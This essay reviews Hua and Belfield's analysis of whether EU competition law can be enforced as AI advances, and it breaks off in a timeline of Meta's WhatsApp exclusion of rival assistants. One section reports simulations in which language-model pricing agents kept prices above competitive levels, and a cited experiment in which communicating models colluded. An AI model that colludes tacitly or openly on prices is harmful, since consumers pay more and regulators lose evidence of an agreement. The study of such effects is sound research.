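# Hua and Belfield on whether EU competition law can be enforced as AI advances

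## The paper, the EU rules it examines and its four tests of enforcement

Competition law stops firms from escaping competition, for instance by fixing prices with rivals or using a strong market position to shut rivals out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is its main enforcer in the European Union. In *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* (2023), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked whether these rules could still work if artificial intelligence became far more capable, developed very fast, or came under the control of a few firms or a state. They concluded that enforcement would weaken badly in some of these scenarios, but that in many others competition law would remain a powerful way to influence how companies build AI.

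Hua is a competition lawyer who has represented technology companies before the Commission, and Belfield is a policy researcher. They began this work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and that background shows in their main interest, "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would rival that of the industrial revolution.

### From cooperation to enforcement

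The project started with a different question, whether AI firms that cooperate on safety could break EU competition law. People who study AI governance commonly worry that firms racing each other to build powerful systems may skimp on safety, and researchers had proposed that the firms cooperate instead. Cooperation between competitors is suspect under competition law, so *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen proposals for possible breaches.

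Twelve of the fourteen were things companies could do straight away, such as sharing reports of safety incidents, lending each other staff or agreeing on benchmarks. The other two were for a time when AI is much more advanced. Under the Windfall Clause, a company promises to redistribute part of its profits if they pass a certain threshold. The Assist Clause comes from OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned" developer that gets close to building AI able to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

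Two leading developers might adopt the Assist Clause by agreeing that whichever falls behind will stand down and help the other. This is an agreement not to compete, and it may breach the EU ban on anticompetitive agreements from the day they make it, even if neither ever has to stand down. If one developer adopts the same policy alone, without sounding out its rivals, there is no agreement and the ban does not apply. Much of Hua and Belfield's advice is that developers should act alone where they can, share only what the safety purpose needs, and send sensitive data through a third party. They thought that with such precautions, EU law need not be an insurmountable obstacle to cooperation.

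All of that concerns what is legal. In their later work, Hua and Belfield take the rules as given and ask whether anyone could enforce them. They had already touched on this question in the 2021 article, where they considered the objection that a rich company might treat a fine as a cost of doing business. They replied that the Commission has other powers, which are described below. They also announced follow-up papers on topics including abuse of dominance and the Commission's power to compel foreign firms. In August 2022 they set out the framework in a short essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022). A note above the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum described it as a short version of a full-length paper awaiting publication. The longer paper appeared in 2023 at AIES, an academic conference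 on AI, ethics and society.

Strong enforcement of competition law could work against AI safety, because an authority that can break up a cartel can also break up an agreement between AI companies to slow development. Hua and Belfield acknowledge this in their 2022 essay, where they call competition law a tool that could help or hinder the other aims of AI governance.

### The rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It binds "undertakings", the legal term for any entity engaged in economic activity, which can include a non-profit. As Hua and Belfield explain in their 2021 article, "agreement" is also a broad term that covers gentlemen's agreements and practical coordination short of a deal. The Commission does not have to prove that price fixing and similar arrangements affect the market, but it must do so for less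 obvious ones. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that the agreement does not let them eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance is market power that lets a firm act largely independently of its rivals and customers. Dominance itself is lawful, and a firm may gain it by outperforming its rivals. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), a market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough by itself to show dominance, while dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. Abuse includes pricing below cost to drive out rivals, tying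 one product to another and, in some circumstances, refusing to supply. The Commission adopted these guidelines on 3 September 2026, three years after Hua and Belfield's paper. They do not bind the EU courts, which have final authority to interpret Article 102.

The Commission enforces both articles alongside national competition authorities and national courts, according to the textbook chapter *EU competition law*. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. In 2021, Hua and Belfield cited fines of €4.3 billion for Google and €997 million for Qualcomm, both in 2018, and €1.06 billion for Intel in 2009. The EU's General Court annulled the Qualcomm and Intel fines in 2022.

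Under EU merger control, companies whose turnover exceeds set thresholds must notify the Commission of a merger or acquisition and wait for clearance before completing it. National authorities review many smaller deals. Under the EU's Merger Regulation of 2004, a company that goes ahead without clearance also risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover. Because the thresholds depend on turnover, harmful acquisitions of young companies with valuable technology but hardly any sales can escape review, a danger that a contributor to the Network Law Review considers even more pressing with AI. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this gap somewhat in *Towercast* (2023), which held that a national authority may treat a deal that fell below every threshold as an abuse of dominance after the fact. Authorities have examined multiple AI partnerships under EU and UK merger rules and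 eventually cleared all of them without conditions, according to Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*.

The newest of the rules is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which strictly speaking complements competition law. Under Articles 101 and 102, the Commission has to investigate conduct case by case, usually after it has happened. The DMA instead has it designate certain large platforms as "gatekeepers", which must then obey a list of duties and prohibitions from the outset, such as limits on favouring their own services and requirements to let other companies' products work with theirs. The Commission enforces the DMA and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its global turnover, or 20% for repeated violations, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*.

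### Effective enforceability

Hua and Belfield use the term "effective enforceability" for how effective competition law is in achieving its objectives. The definition leaves the objectives to the law itself. In 2021 they listed lower prices, better products, more innovation and less concentration of power among the benefits of competition. They did not list making AI safe, although they hope that it will follow.

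Many things could affect enforceability, and in the 2022 essay the authors pick out four.

**Jurisdiction.** The conduct must fall within the reach of EU law. This is usually easy to establish for private companies, even American or Chinese ones, because the Commission can act against conduct abroad that has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. It can also reach a foreign parent company through a European subsidiary. Jurisdiction over states is harder to establish because sovereign immunity may protect them.

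**Absence of loopholes.** The text of the law, and the way courts apply it, must match what the legislators intended.

**Detection** requires regulators to have the independence, resources and expertise to find a breach and bring a successful case. These are separate requirements, since an authority might see what a company is doing but lack the staff to prove it or the political freedom to try.

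**Remedy or sanction.** The outcome must address the harm. A large fine that leaves the market as closed as before would fail here.

### A refusal of compute

An invented case shows what the tests require. Nimbus, an American company, has 60% of the European market for renting out the specialised chips that developers use to train AI. It also builds its own AI models. Lark, a small developer in Lyon with a competing model, asks to rent enough chips ("compute") to train the next version, but Nimbus refuses.

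Jurisdiction is no problem. Nimbus is a private company selling services in the EU, and its refusal hurts a competitor there.

Whether there is a loophole depends on why Nimbus bought the chips. In its 2026 guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes between an input that a dominant firm developed for others to use and one that it developed solely for itself. If Nimbus built its data centres to rent them out, turning Lark away may count as an "access restriction". The Commission would then have to show that Nimbus departed from normal competition and that the refusal was capable of excluding rivals, but not that Lark had no alternative.

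If Nimbus built this cluster only to train its own models, two stricter conditions apply. The chips must be indispensable to Lark, and the refusal must be capable of eliminating all effective competition from Lark. The chips would normally not count as indispensable if Lark could rent elsewhere, even on worse terms. So a dominant firm that wants to keep rivals away from its best hardware has some reason to reserve it for itself from the start.

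Hua and Belfield's test for a loophole refers to the intentions of legislators, which are not much help here. The ban on abuse of dominance dates from 1957, but the stricter conditions come from the EU courts. The Commission defends those conditions as protecting freedom of contract and the incentive to invest. Judges made the rule lenient on purpose, so Nimbus is relying on a deliberate policy rather than a loophole. Someone who thinks that compute is the key to the whole AI industry may well find that policy too lenient and argue against it.

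Nimbus's refusal looks easier to detect than a secret cartel, because the victim knows about it. Lark can complain, although it lacks the power of the complainants who, as Hua and Belfield point out in the 2021 article, drove the Commission's cases against Google and Microsoft. Proving abuse would be harder. Nimbus will say that the relevant market is cloud computing in general, where its share might be 20%. It will also say that shares in a young industry mean little, and the Commission accepts that high shares may be fleeting in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles. Nimbus could also make its conduct harder to detect by answering Lark's emails slowly and keeping its terms vague instead of refusing outright. The guidelines list both tactics as possible abuses, but Lark could lose months before it was sure that this was not an ordinary delay.

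The last issue is the remedy. Besides fining Nimbus, the Commission could order it to supply Lark on particular terms and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeyed. Microsoft incurred €280.5 million in such daily penalties for withholding technical information that rivals needed to make their products work with its own. If milder remedies would not be enough, the Commission can force a company to sell assets.

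But Lark doesn't have time for a long investigation. Hua and Belfield say the Google Search investigation lasted eight years, and a developer that cannot train a model this year may not exist in two. Lark's best hope is interim measures, temporary orders that the Commission can make during an investigation to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. In 2026, the Commission used them to order Meta, which had shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, to restore their access while the case went on, as described in European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*.

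The DMA might one day offer another route. In *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers even though they do not meet the usual size thresholds. TechCentral.ie's *European Commission considers classifying AWS and Azure as gatekeepers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the Commission's preliminary view was that they should. If the Commission designates them, the two companies would have six months to comply.

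### Changing one thing at a time

The Nimbus case assumes a world much like the present one. Hua and Belfield want to know what would happen to the four tests in less familiar worlds. Experts disagree widely about how AI will develop, so Hua and Belfield make no forecast. They vary one feature of AI development, which they call a variable, while holding everything else equal, and reason about the effect on enforcement.

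The 2022 essay examines six variables. Hua and Belfield's arguments about each one mostly concern one or two of the four tests, or three for speed. They do not grade every scenario on every test.

| Variable | Range of scenarios | Tests mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | From today's systems to superintelligence | Detection |
| Speed of development | From gradual progress to a rapid "take-off" | Loopholes, detection, remedy |
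| Key inputs | Algorithms, compute or data as the scarce resource | Detection, remedy |
| Technical design | From a single agent to many separate services | Detection, remedy |
| Number of actors | From one leading developer to hundreds | Detection |
| Nature of the actors | From private companies to states | Jurisdiction |

Hua and Belfield reason qualitatively, collecting no data and assigning no probabilities. When they conclude in the essay that enforceability "remains strong in many scenarios", "many" refers to the futures they have imagined, not to how likely those futures are. They also write that they sought to reduce the uncertainty about AI's future, which seems to slightly overstate what their method can do. It can help a regulator identify which developments to worry about.

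Ioannis Lianos takes a different approach in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, which covers quantum computing and synthetic biology as well as AI. The paper starts from four features these technologies share: asymmetry, rapid evolution, a wide variety of uses, and autonomy. Lianos treats these features as interconnected, whereas Hua and Belfield's procedure requires them to consider one variable while holding the others constant, at least for the sake of argument.

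The 2023 paper keeps the approach but has five variables, and the technical design of AI systems is no longer a separate one. Hua and Belfield also add two subjects that are absent from the essay, and timing largely explains both additions. Generative AI, which produces text and images, became a mass product with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the essay came out. Hua and Belfield warn that its growth could further concentrate power in the largest technology companies. The DMA was still a proposal when they described it in 2021, and it entered into force in the same month as ChatGPT's release. It changes what the detection test requires, because the Commission can enforce the duties of a designated gatekeeper without first proving that the company is dominant.

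## Computing power, data and system design: what regulators can measure and divide

Two of the variables in Hua and Belfield's 2022 essay are the inputs that AI developers need and the technical design of the systems they build. If progress depends mainly on compute, or if advanced AI takes the form of many separate services, Hua and Belfield expect that regulators could more easily work out what a company controls and take some of it away.

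### The argument for compute

According to the Verfassungsblog essay, progress in AI depends on algorithmic innovation, compute and data. Hua and Belfield suppose that one of these inputs is scarcer than the others and acts as a bottleneck. A company that controls it may well have market power, which the Commission has to assess in abuse cases and merger reviews. They argue that enforcement is easier if the bottleneck is compute. Regulators can count compute, so market power is easier to prove. Remedies are also easier, because a company can hand over hardware to a rival or, as a condition of a merger, sell enough of it to create a new competitor. The other two inputs are harder to divide, because engineers might leave and data protection law limits what a company may do with personal data.

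The essay lists algorithms, compute and data as the inputs, but then inconsistently compares compute with data and talent. Presumably talent stands in for algorithms, since skilled people invent them, but the two call for different remedies. Nobody can order a researcher to work for a rival, whereas a company can license the code and know-how behind an existing algorithm. The Commission similarly made Microsoft disclose technical information. If algorithms were the bottleneck, regulators might do better than the essay suggests.

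### How scarce compute is

Compute is expensive. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. A company like Lark, the invented developer in Lyon, therefore has more places to look for chips, but a weaker legal claim against any one supplier that refuses to supply it.

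Compute depends on AI chips, which need a processor, specialised memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that chip counts alone do not show which of these is limiting production. If memory is the scarce part, memory makers hold some of the market power, and dividing up a cloud company's data centres would not reduce it.

Other writers point to several inputs rather than one. Zheng (2025), in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, treats data and compute together as key determinants of market power. Cunha Rodrigues (2025), in *Crafting the Regulatory Ecosystem for AI*, adds skilled workers and experimentation. Hua and Belfield would not deny that all of these matter, and they use the idea of a bottleneck to think the problem through. Still, if a regulator frees up one input, another may hold rivals back just as much.

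### Counting chips

The claim that regulators can measure compute is fairly well supported. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, even though Epoch AI has no power to demand documents. Nothing comparable exists for training data. Zheng notes that many developers disclose little beyond their use of a mix of public and proprietary sources.

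Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates. Under the Commission's 2026 guidelines, a share that high would normally be enough to show dominance, if it lasted and if this were the right market. Both conditions are open to argument. The figure includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, and Nvidia's share would be higher without them. Nvidia could also argue that its lead may not last, because the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. France's long investigation of Nvidia shows that a case can be slow even when the market is measurable. The investigation was almost complete in July 2026, according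 to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip ownership is therefore highly concentrated, but the five firms are rivals, and a dominance case normally concerns the power of one firm.

Even the unit of measurement is open to dispute. Epoch AI converts every chip into "H100 equivalents", based on the peak speed of a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy, and for most of its estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. Growth also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.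 The Commission can demand companies' records, which would narrow the uncertainty range, but it would still have to choose a unit, and a company under investigation would prefer whichever measure made it look smaller.

The more serious difficulty is that companies often use chips they do not own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. According to Epoch AI's listing, Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to SpaceXAI, a competing developer. Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other businesses and its cloud customers. A table of chip owners would therefore almost leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading AI developers. The Commission would have to read the rental contracts to find out which companies have power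 over others.

### Moving data and hardware

The essay's argument about remedies is weaker, beginning with its contrast between hardware and data. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google, under the DMA, to share anonymised data on searches, rankings, clicks and views with competing search engines and AI chatbots on fair terms. Google has until January 2027 to start, according to Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at Linklaters. Privacy law evidently does not rule out a data remedy, although removing personal details may make the data less useful. Google can also give data to a rival and still keep it, which it cannot do with hardware. It is unclear how much this will help chatbot developers, since Zheng argues that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models.

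Hardware also loses its value to a rival quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the slower rate, quarterly sales still become about six times as large in two years. If the Commission ordered a company to sell a cluster equal to a tenth of one quarter's worldwide sales, and the sale went through two years later, the cluster would by then equal less than a fiftieth of a quarter's sales. A duty to rent out a share of capacity at fair prices would keep pace with this growth better, but someone would have to supervise it for years, a burden that a sale avoids.

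Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so most of it is outside Europe. But the Commission addresses its orders to companies, so in principle it can require one to sell assets outside Europe. It does this in merger cases. When Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, the Commission's conditions included the sale of seed and research businesses around the world to BASF.

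Bayer agreed because it wanted the merger. A company that has abused its dominance has no such reason to cooperate, and the Commission can force it to sell assets only as a last resort. The Commission has begun to revise the 2003 regulation that sets this limit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. To make Nimbus sell a data centre in Ohio, the Commission would have to show that the sale was necessary to end harm in Europe and that renting capacity to Lark would not be enough. If Nimbus still refused to sell, the Commission could fine it but could not seize the data centre.

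The nearest precedent comes from biotechnology. In 2021 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, bought Grail, an American company developing a blood test for cancer. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022 and ordered Illumina to undo it in 2023. Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024, so two foreign companies can be separated. But American regulators also wanted the separation, and it is hard to say what the EU order would have achieved alone. Less than three months later, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have reviewed the deal.

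### Influence without a merger

Grail had no sales in Europe, so the purchase fell below every turnover threshold. The Commission had relied on Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer a deal to it. In guidance from 2021, it had invited referrals even from authorities that could not have reviewed the deal under their own law. The Court rejected this in September 2024. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition* summarises the judgment as barring the Commission from encouraging or accepting such referrals. The Court wanted companies to be able to tell in advance whether anyone would review their deal. The Commission then withdrew its guidance.

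AI widens the gap, because a large company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. It can take a minority stake, become the developer's main supplier of compute, or hire its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, a developer of chatbots, including two of its founders, and paid for a licence to its technology. Inflection remained a separate company. The Commission considered this a merger in substance, and seven EU countries asked it to investigate. They withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment, and the Commission dropped the matter.

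Inflection also complicates the essay's view of talent. Hua and Belfield are right that a regulator cannot transfer engineers to a rival, but a rich company can easily hire them. The essay's example of a structural remedy is a sale of compute as part of a merger, so an arrangement that avoids merger review also removes the opportunity to impose that remedy.

This comes closer to a loophole, in Hua and Belfield's sense, than Nimbus's refusal to supply. Legislators chose turnover thresholds deliberately, but presumably not to let a company absorb a developer's staff without review.

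The Commission has since turned to countries whose authorities can "call in" deals below the usual thresholds, as Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company with negligible revenue, and referred it to the Commission, which found no competition concerns, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Nvidia still sued, arguing that the referral breached the Illumina judgment because Italy's powers were loosely defined and discretionary, according to the notice on EUR-Lex. At the hearing in March 2026, EU judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts, as Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*. A ruling for Nvidia would also close much of this route. Cunha Rodrigues, who heads the Portuguese competition authority, recommends also considering thresholds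 based on market share, which Portugal already has. An authority can also challenge a completed deal as an abuse under *Towercast*, but only if the buyer was already dominant.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, or Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Of the five deals it considered, it assessed only the Inflection deal on its merits, and found no serious harm to competition. Malloch and colleagues describe the British and EU reviews of AI partnerships as clearances, but the other four British decisions are poor evidence that those partnerships are harmless.

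There is a respectable case that AI partnerships are useful. *AI Partnerships and Competition*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that they give start-ups the capital, infrastructure and customers they need to grow, and that AI markets show plenty of entry, falling prices and intense rivalry. It warns that subjecting more deals to merger control would create legal uncertainty and deter helpful ones. The supply contracts offer some support for this view. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, so neither depends on a single partner. Without such deals, Anthropic might never have become a serious competitor to Google. But Google is both its supplier and its rival, and a developer with bills of $10 billion a quarter cannot easily risk a dispute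 with its suppliers. The benefits so far seem real, and the risk is mostly about what suppliers could do later, which favours keeping a power to review these deals over presuming that they are harmful.

Reform has moved only partly in that direction. Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU* reports that the Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would extend scrutiny to labour markets, non-controlling minority stakes and AI, while giving more credit to deals that promote innovation and giving small innovative companies a clearer path. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. Meyring, Hoolihan and colleagues write in *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* that officials were already applying the new approach to live cases. However, guidelines can only change how the Commission assesses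 deals it has the power to review, so they cannot lower the thresholds or make a cloud contract count as a merger.

The Commission is in a strong position once it can review a deal. In September 2026 the General Court upheld its decision to block Booking, the hotel website, from buying the flight agency eTraveli, though Booking can still appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, explains that an increase in market share of a few tenths of a per cent may be enough to block a deal if it helps to preserve a weak market. The sharp contrast with Inflection comes from the rules about which deals the Commission may examine.

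### Many agents, one model

In the essay's other hopeful scenario, AI takes the form of what the researcher Eric Drexler called "Comprehensive AI Services" in 2019, a collection of specialised systems that together can do what a general AI could. Hua and Belfield argue that competition law would work better on such a collection than on the opposite extreme, a single agent that pursues goals across many kinds of task. The services must communicate through clearly defined channels, which someone can monitor even if the inside of each service is opaque. They are also technically separable, so a regulator could turn each into an independent company. A single agent would be harder to split, though Hua and Belfield add that several companies could each have one.

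Today's systems fit neither description well. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) defines agentic AI as several coordinated agents that break down tasks, use outside tools and work for long periods with limited supervision. Developers can now run thousands of agents at once. One plans, others write code or check results, and they pass messages to each other. This looks rather like Drexler's collection, but the agents may all be copies of the same model with different instructions.

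Suppose Nimbus sells a coding service, a research service and a customer-support service, all running on one large model. The Commission could make Nimbus sell off its coding business. The buyer would get the customers, the brand and the surrounding software, but would have to rent the model from Nimbus, its competitor. Splitting the model into three would not help, because engineers cannot separate its ability to write code from the rest of the model.

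However, Nimbus could give the buyer a copy of the model. The essay does not mention this option, which may be the better remedy for systems of this kind because both companies would have the whole model and neither would depend on the other for it. The buyer would still need compute to run the copy, which would fall behind as soon as Nimbus trained a successor. Handing out copies of a very capable model also makes theft and misuse more likely. That should concern anyone who, like Hua and Belfield, wants competition law to serve safety.

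Their point about monitoring is stronger, because agents that exchange written messages can leave a record for an investigator to read. But such records have limited value for competition law, because most abuses are things a company does, such as refusing to supply a rival or tying two products together, and the evidence is in contracts and emails. Messages between agents become important when the AI itself carries out the conduct, for example by setting prices or ranking a rival's products.

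In practice the Commission has concentrated on how one company's products connect to another's. Alongside the order on search data, it required Google to give rival AI assistants the same quality of access to Android phones that its own assistant, Gemini, has. Malloch and colleagues give the deadline as July 2027. An order like this works however many agents make up Gemini, because the Commission only has to specify how outsiders connect to the phone.

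## Capable systems and fast development: whether regulators can detect and act in time

An order to open phones to rival AI assistants helps only if the Commission knows about the problem and acts while the rivals are still in business. Hua and Belfield expect both to become harder as AI grows more capable and develops faster.

### Concealment and influence

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Hua and Belfield argue that competition law works better, other things being equal, when AI is less capable. With transformative AI, a company could hide its part in a cartel or the extent of its market power. Hua and Belfield mention better communications, surveillance and financial structures as possible ways to do this, but do not explain how these would work.

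The Commission has learned of many cartels by offering immunity from fines to the first member that confesses and supplies evidence. If AI agents set a cartel's prices and check that everyone sticks to them, fewer employees will know that the cartel exists, so fewer could confess. Market power seems harder to conceal than a cartel, since customers and rivals can usually tell which firms they depend on.

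Advanced AI could also make its owner very rich. Hua and Belfield think conspicuous wealth might provoke a backlash and closer scrutiny, while less visible wealth might lead to "extreme regulatory capture", leaving regulators unwilling to bring a case. But conspicuous wealth could also lead to capture, since a company can lobby and hire former officials with money that everyone knows about. An authority might then face public demands for action and pressure to do nothing at the same time.

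### High prices without a cartel

Experiments with AI pricing agents raise a different problem, which is that companies might get cartel prices with no cartel to hide.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market with two firms selling similar products. A separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price for 300 periods. After each period, it saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive benchmark was 1.47, the price two firms would charge if each maximised its profit for a single period, given the other's price. A monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92.

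The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, which differed by a few lines. In the first, they told the agent not to undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more, and the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. Prices with the first prompt were substantially higher, and sometimes above the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues retested the first prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, and the price averaged 1.79.

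The agents' notes may partly explain this. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in their plans mention a price war, but nearly all of those are about avoiding one, and such sentences are more common with the first prompt. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more.

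Later experiments produced less uniform results. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the same design with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76% of runs with the first prompt, but the average price with the second prompt was below the benchmark.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost in this market. AI agents that read the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high, while agents that received only a summary and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods moved towards the competitive level. To predict prices, an authority therefore needs to know what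 information the agent received and how often it acted, as well as the model and the prompt.

These markets are simple simulations, so the percentages are not forecasts for real shops. But Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative AI for pricing.

EU law has no good way to address the effect if it occurs in real markets. Article 101 covers agreements and looser forms of coordination, but it allows a firm to watch its rivals' prices and adapt its own. If two shops independently bought pricing agents and prices rose, the Commission could see the high prices and still have no case. Hua and Belfield treat capability mainly as a threat to detection, but the problem here is a loophole, or at least a gap that legislators in 1957 could not have considered. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agents exchanged messages to collude, because those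 messages would be evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which AI models that could communicate did so to collude.

Garra also tested some remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive benchmark. Adding another active seller worked best, which is encouraging for traditional competition policy, since much of it aims to keep markets open to newcomers.

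### What authorities gain

Authorities can use capable AI too, for instance to search millions of seized documents or look for suspicious patterns in prices. A pricing agent is also easier to investigate than a sales manager in one respect, because investigators can run it again. Using Fish and colleagues' method of resetting an agent and changing its notes, the Commission could test what price the agent would have set in other circumstances. The company would need to have kept the model version, the prompts and the data, but the rules on cartels and dominance do not require it to keep them.

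The EU's AI Act helps a little. It lets the Commission demand documentation from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It also requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to report anything they find that may be relevant to competition law. However, the Commission may only request what it needs to check compliance with the AI Act, so it cannot use these powers to search for cartels. The powers also apply to a model's developer, while the retailer using the model is more likely to have the evidence about prices.

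### How speed weakens enforcement

Hua and Belfield argue that new technology lets a company do harm in ways that existing rules ought to cover but may not, and that the regulator then struggles to bring a case quickly enough. In the meantime, they argue, competitors leave the market, so a later fine cannot restore competition, and the company makes enough money for the offence to have been worthwhile.

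The Google Shopping case fits most of this. In January 2008 Google began to favour its own price-comparison service in its search results, first in Germany and Britain, while its algorithms pushed rival services down the page. Rivals complained in 2009. The Commission opened proceedings in November 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. The General Court upheld the decision in November 2021, and the Court of Justice did so in September 2024, more than sixteen years after the conduct began. (Hua and Belfield's figure of eight years for the investigation is about right if one counts from the first complaints.)

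The claim about gaps in the rules needs adjusting, though, because Article 102 is open-ended and the courts agreed that it covered what Google had done. The novelty of the conduct still gave Google's lawyers something to argue about until 2024. Technology and legal complexity did not cause all of the delay. The Commission also spent several years trying to negotiate a settlement before it sent formal charges in 2015.

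The damage to rivals came early. The Commission found that some competing sites had suddenly lost 85% of their traffic from Google in Britain, and up to 92% in Germany. A comparison site that loses that much traffic can't wait nine years for a decision.

It is less clear how fast AI itself is advancing. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a marked acceleration at OpenAI. Its *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) reports that the error OpenAI's base models make when predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The two findings concern different companies and different measures, so both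 may be right. The difference matters less for enforcement, because an investigation as long as Google Shopping is too slow at either speed.

### When breaking the law pays

To illustrate the claim about profit, suppose that Nimbus, the chip-renting company from the earlier example, has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion and gains an extra €2 billion a year by driving out rivals.

- Over six years, the abuse brings in €12 billion.
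- The largest possible fine, 10% of turnover, is €5 billion.
- If the chance of detection is one in two, the expected fine is €2.5 billion.

At those odds, Nimbus comes out ahead after fifteen months. Over the full six years, it would profit even if the Commission were certain to catch it. Real fines are also often well below the maximum. Google's 2017 fine, for example, was about 3% of its parent company's turnover.

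Hua and Belfield do not mention that fast growth raises the maximum fine. The cap depends on turnover in the year before the decision, so if Nimbus's turnover had grown to €150 billion by then, the maximum fine would be €15 billion, more than it had gained from the abuse. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the expected fine would be €7.5 billion, which is still too low.

The illustration leaves out claims by victims, which can be large. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay two German price-comparison companies about €572 million. Such claims are also valuable in theory because damages grow with the overcharge. In a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, described by Garra, damages lower the price that a cartel eventually settles on, whereas a fixed fine has no effect on it. The illustration also leaves out anything Nimbus continues to earn after the case because its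 rivals are gone, which would make the abuse even more profitable.

Raising the fine is one way to change these sums. Another is to stop the conduct sooner.

### The WhatsApp order

The Commission tried this with Meta in 2026. In 2022, Meta had opened an interface that lets businesses of all sizes connect their own systems to WhatsApp. AI assistants began using it in 2023, and ChatGPT joined in December 2024. Meta then decided to exclude every AI assistant except its own, Meta AI.

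| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans rival general-purpose assistants, with effect from 15 January 2026 for those already on WhatsApp |
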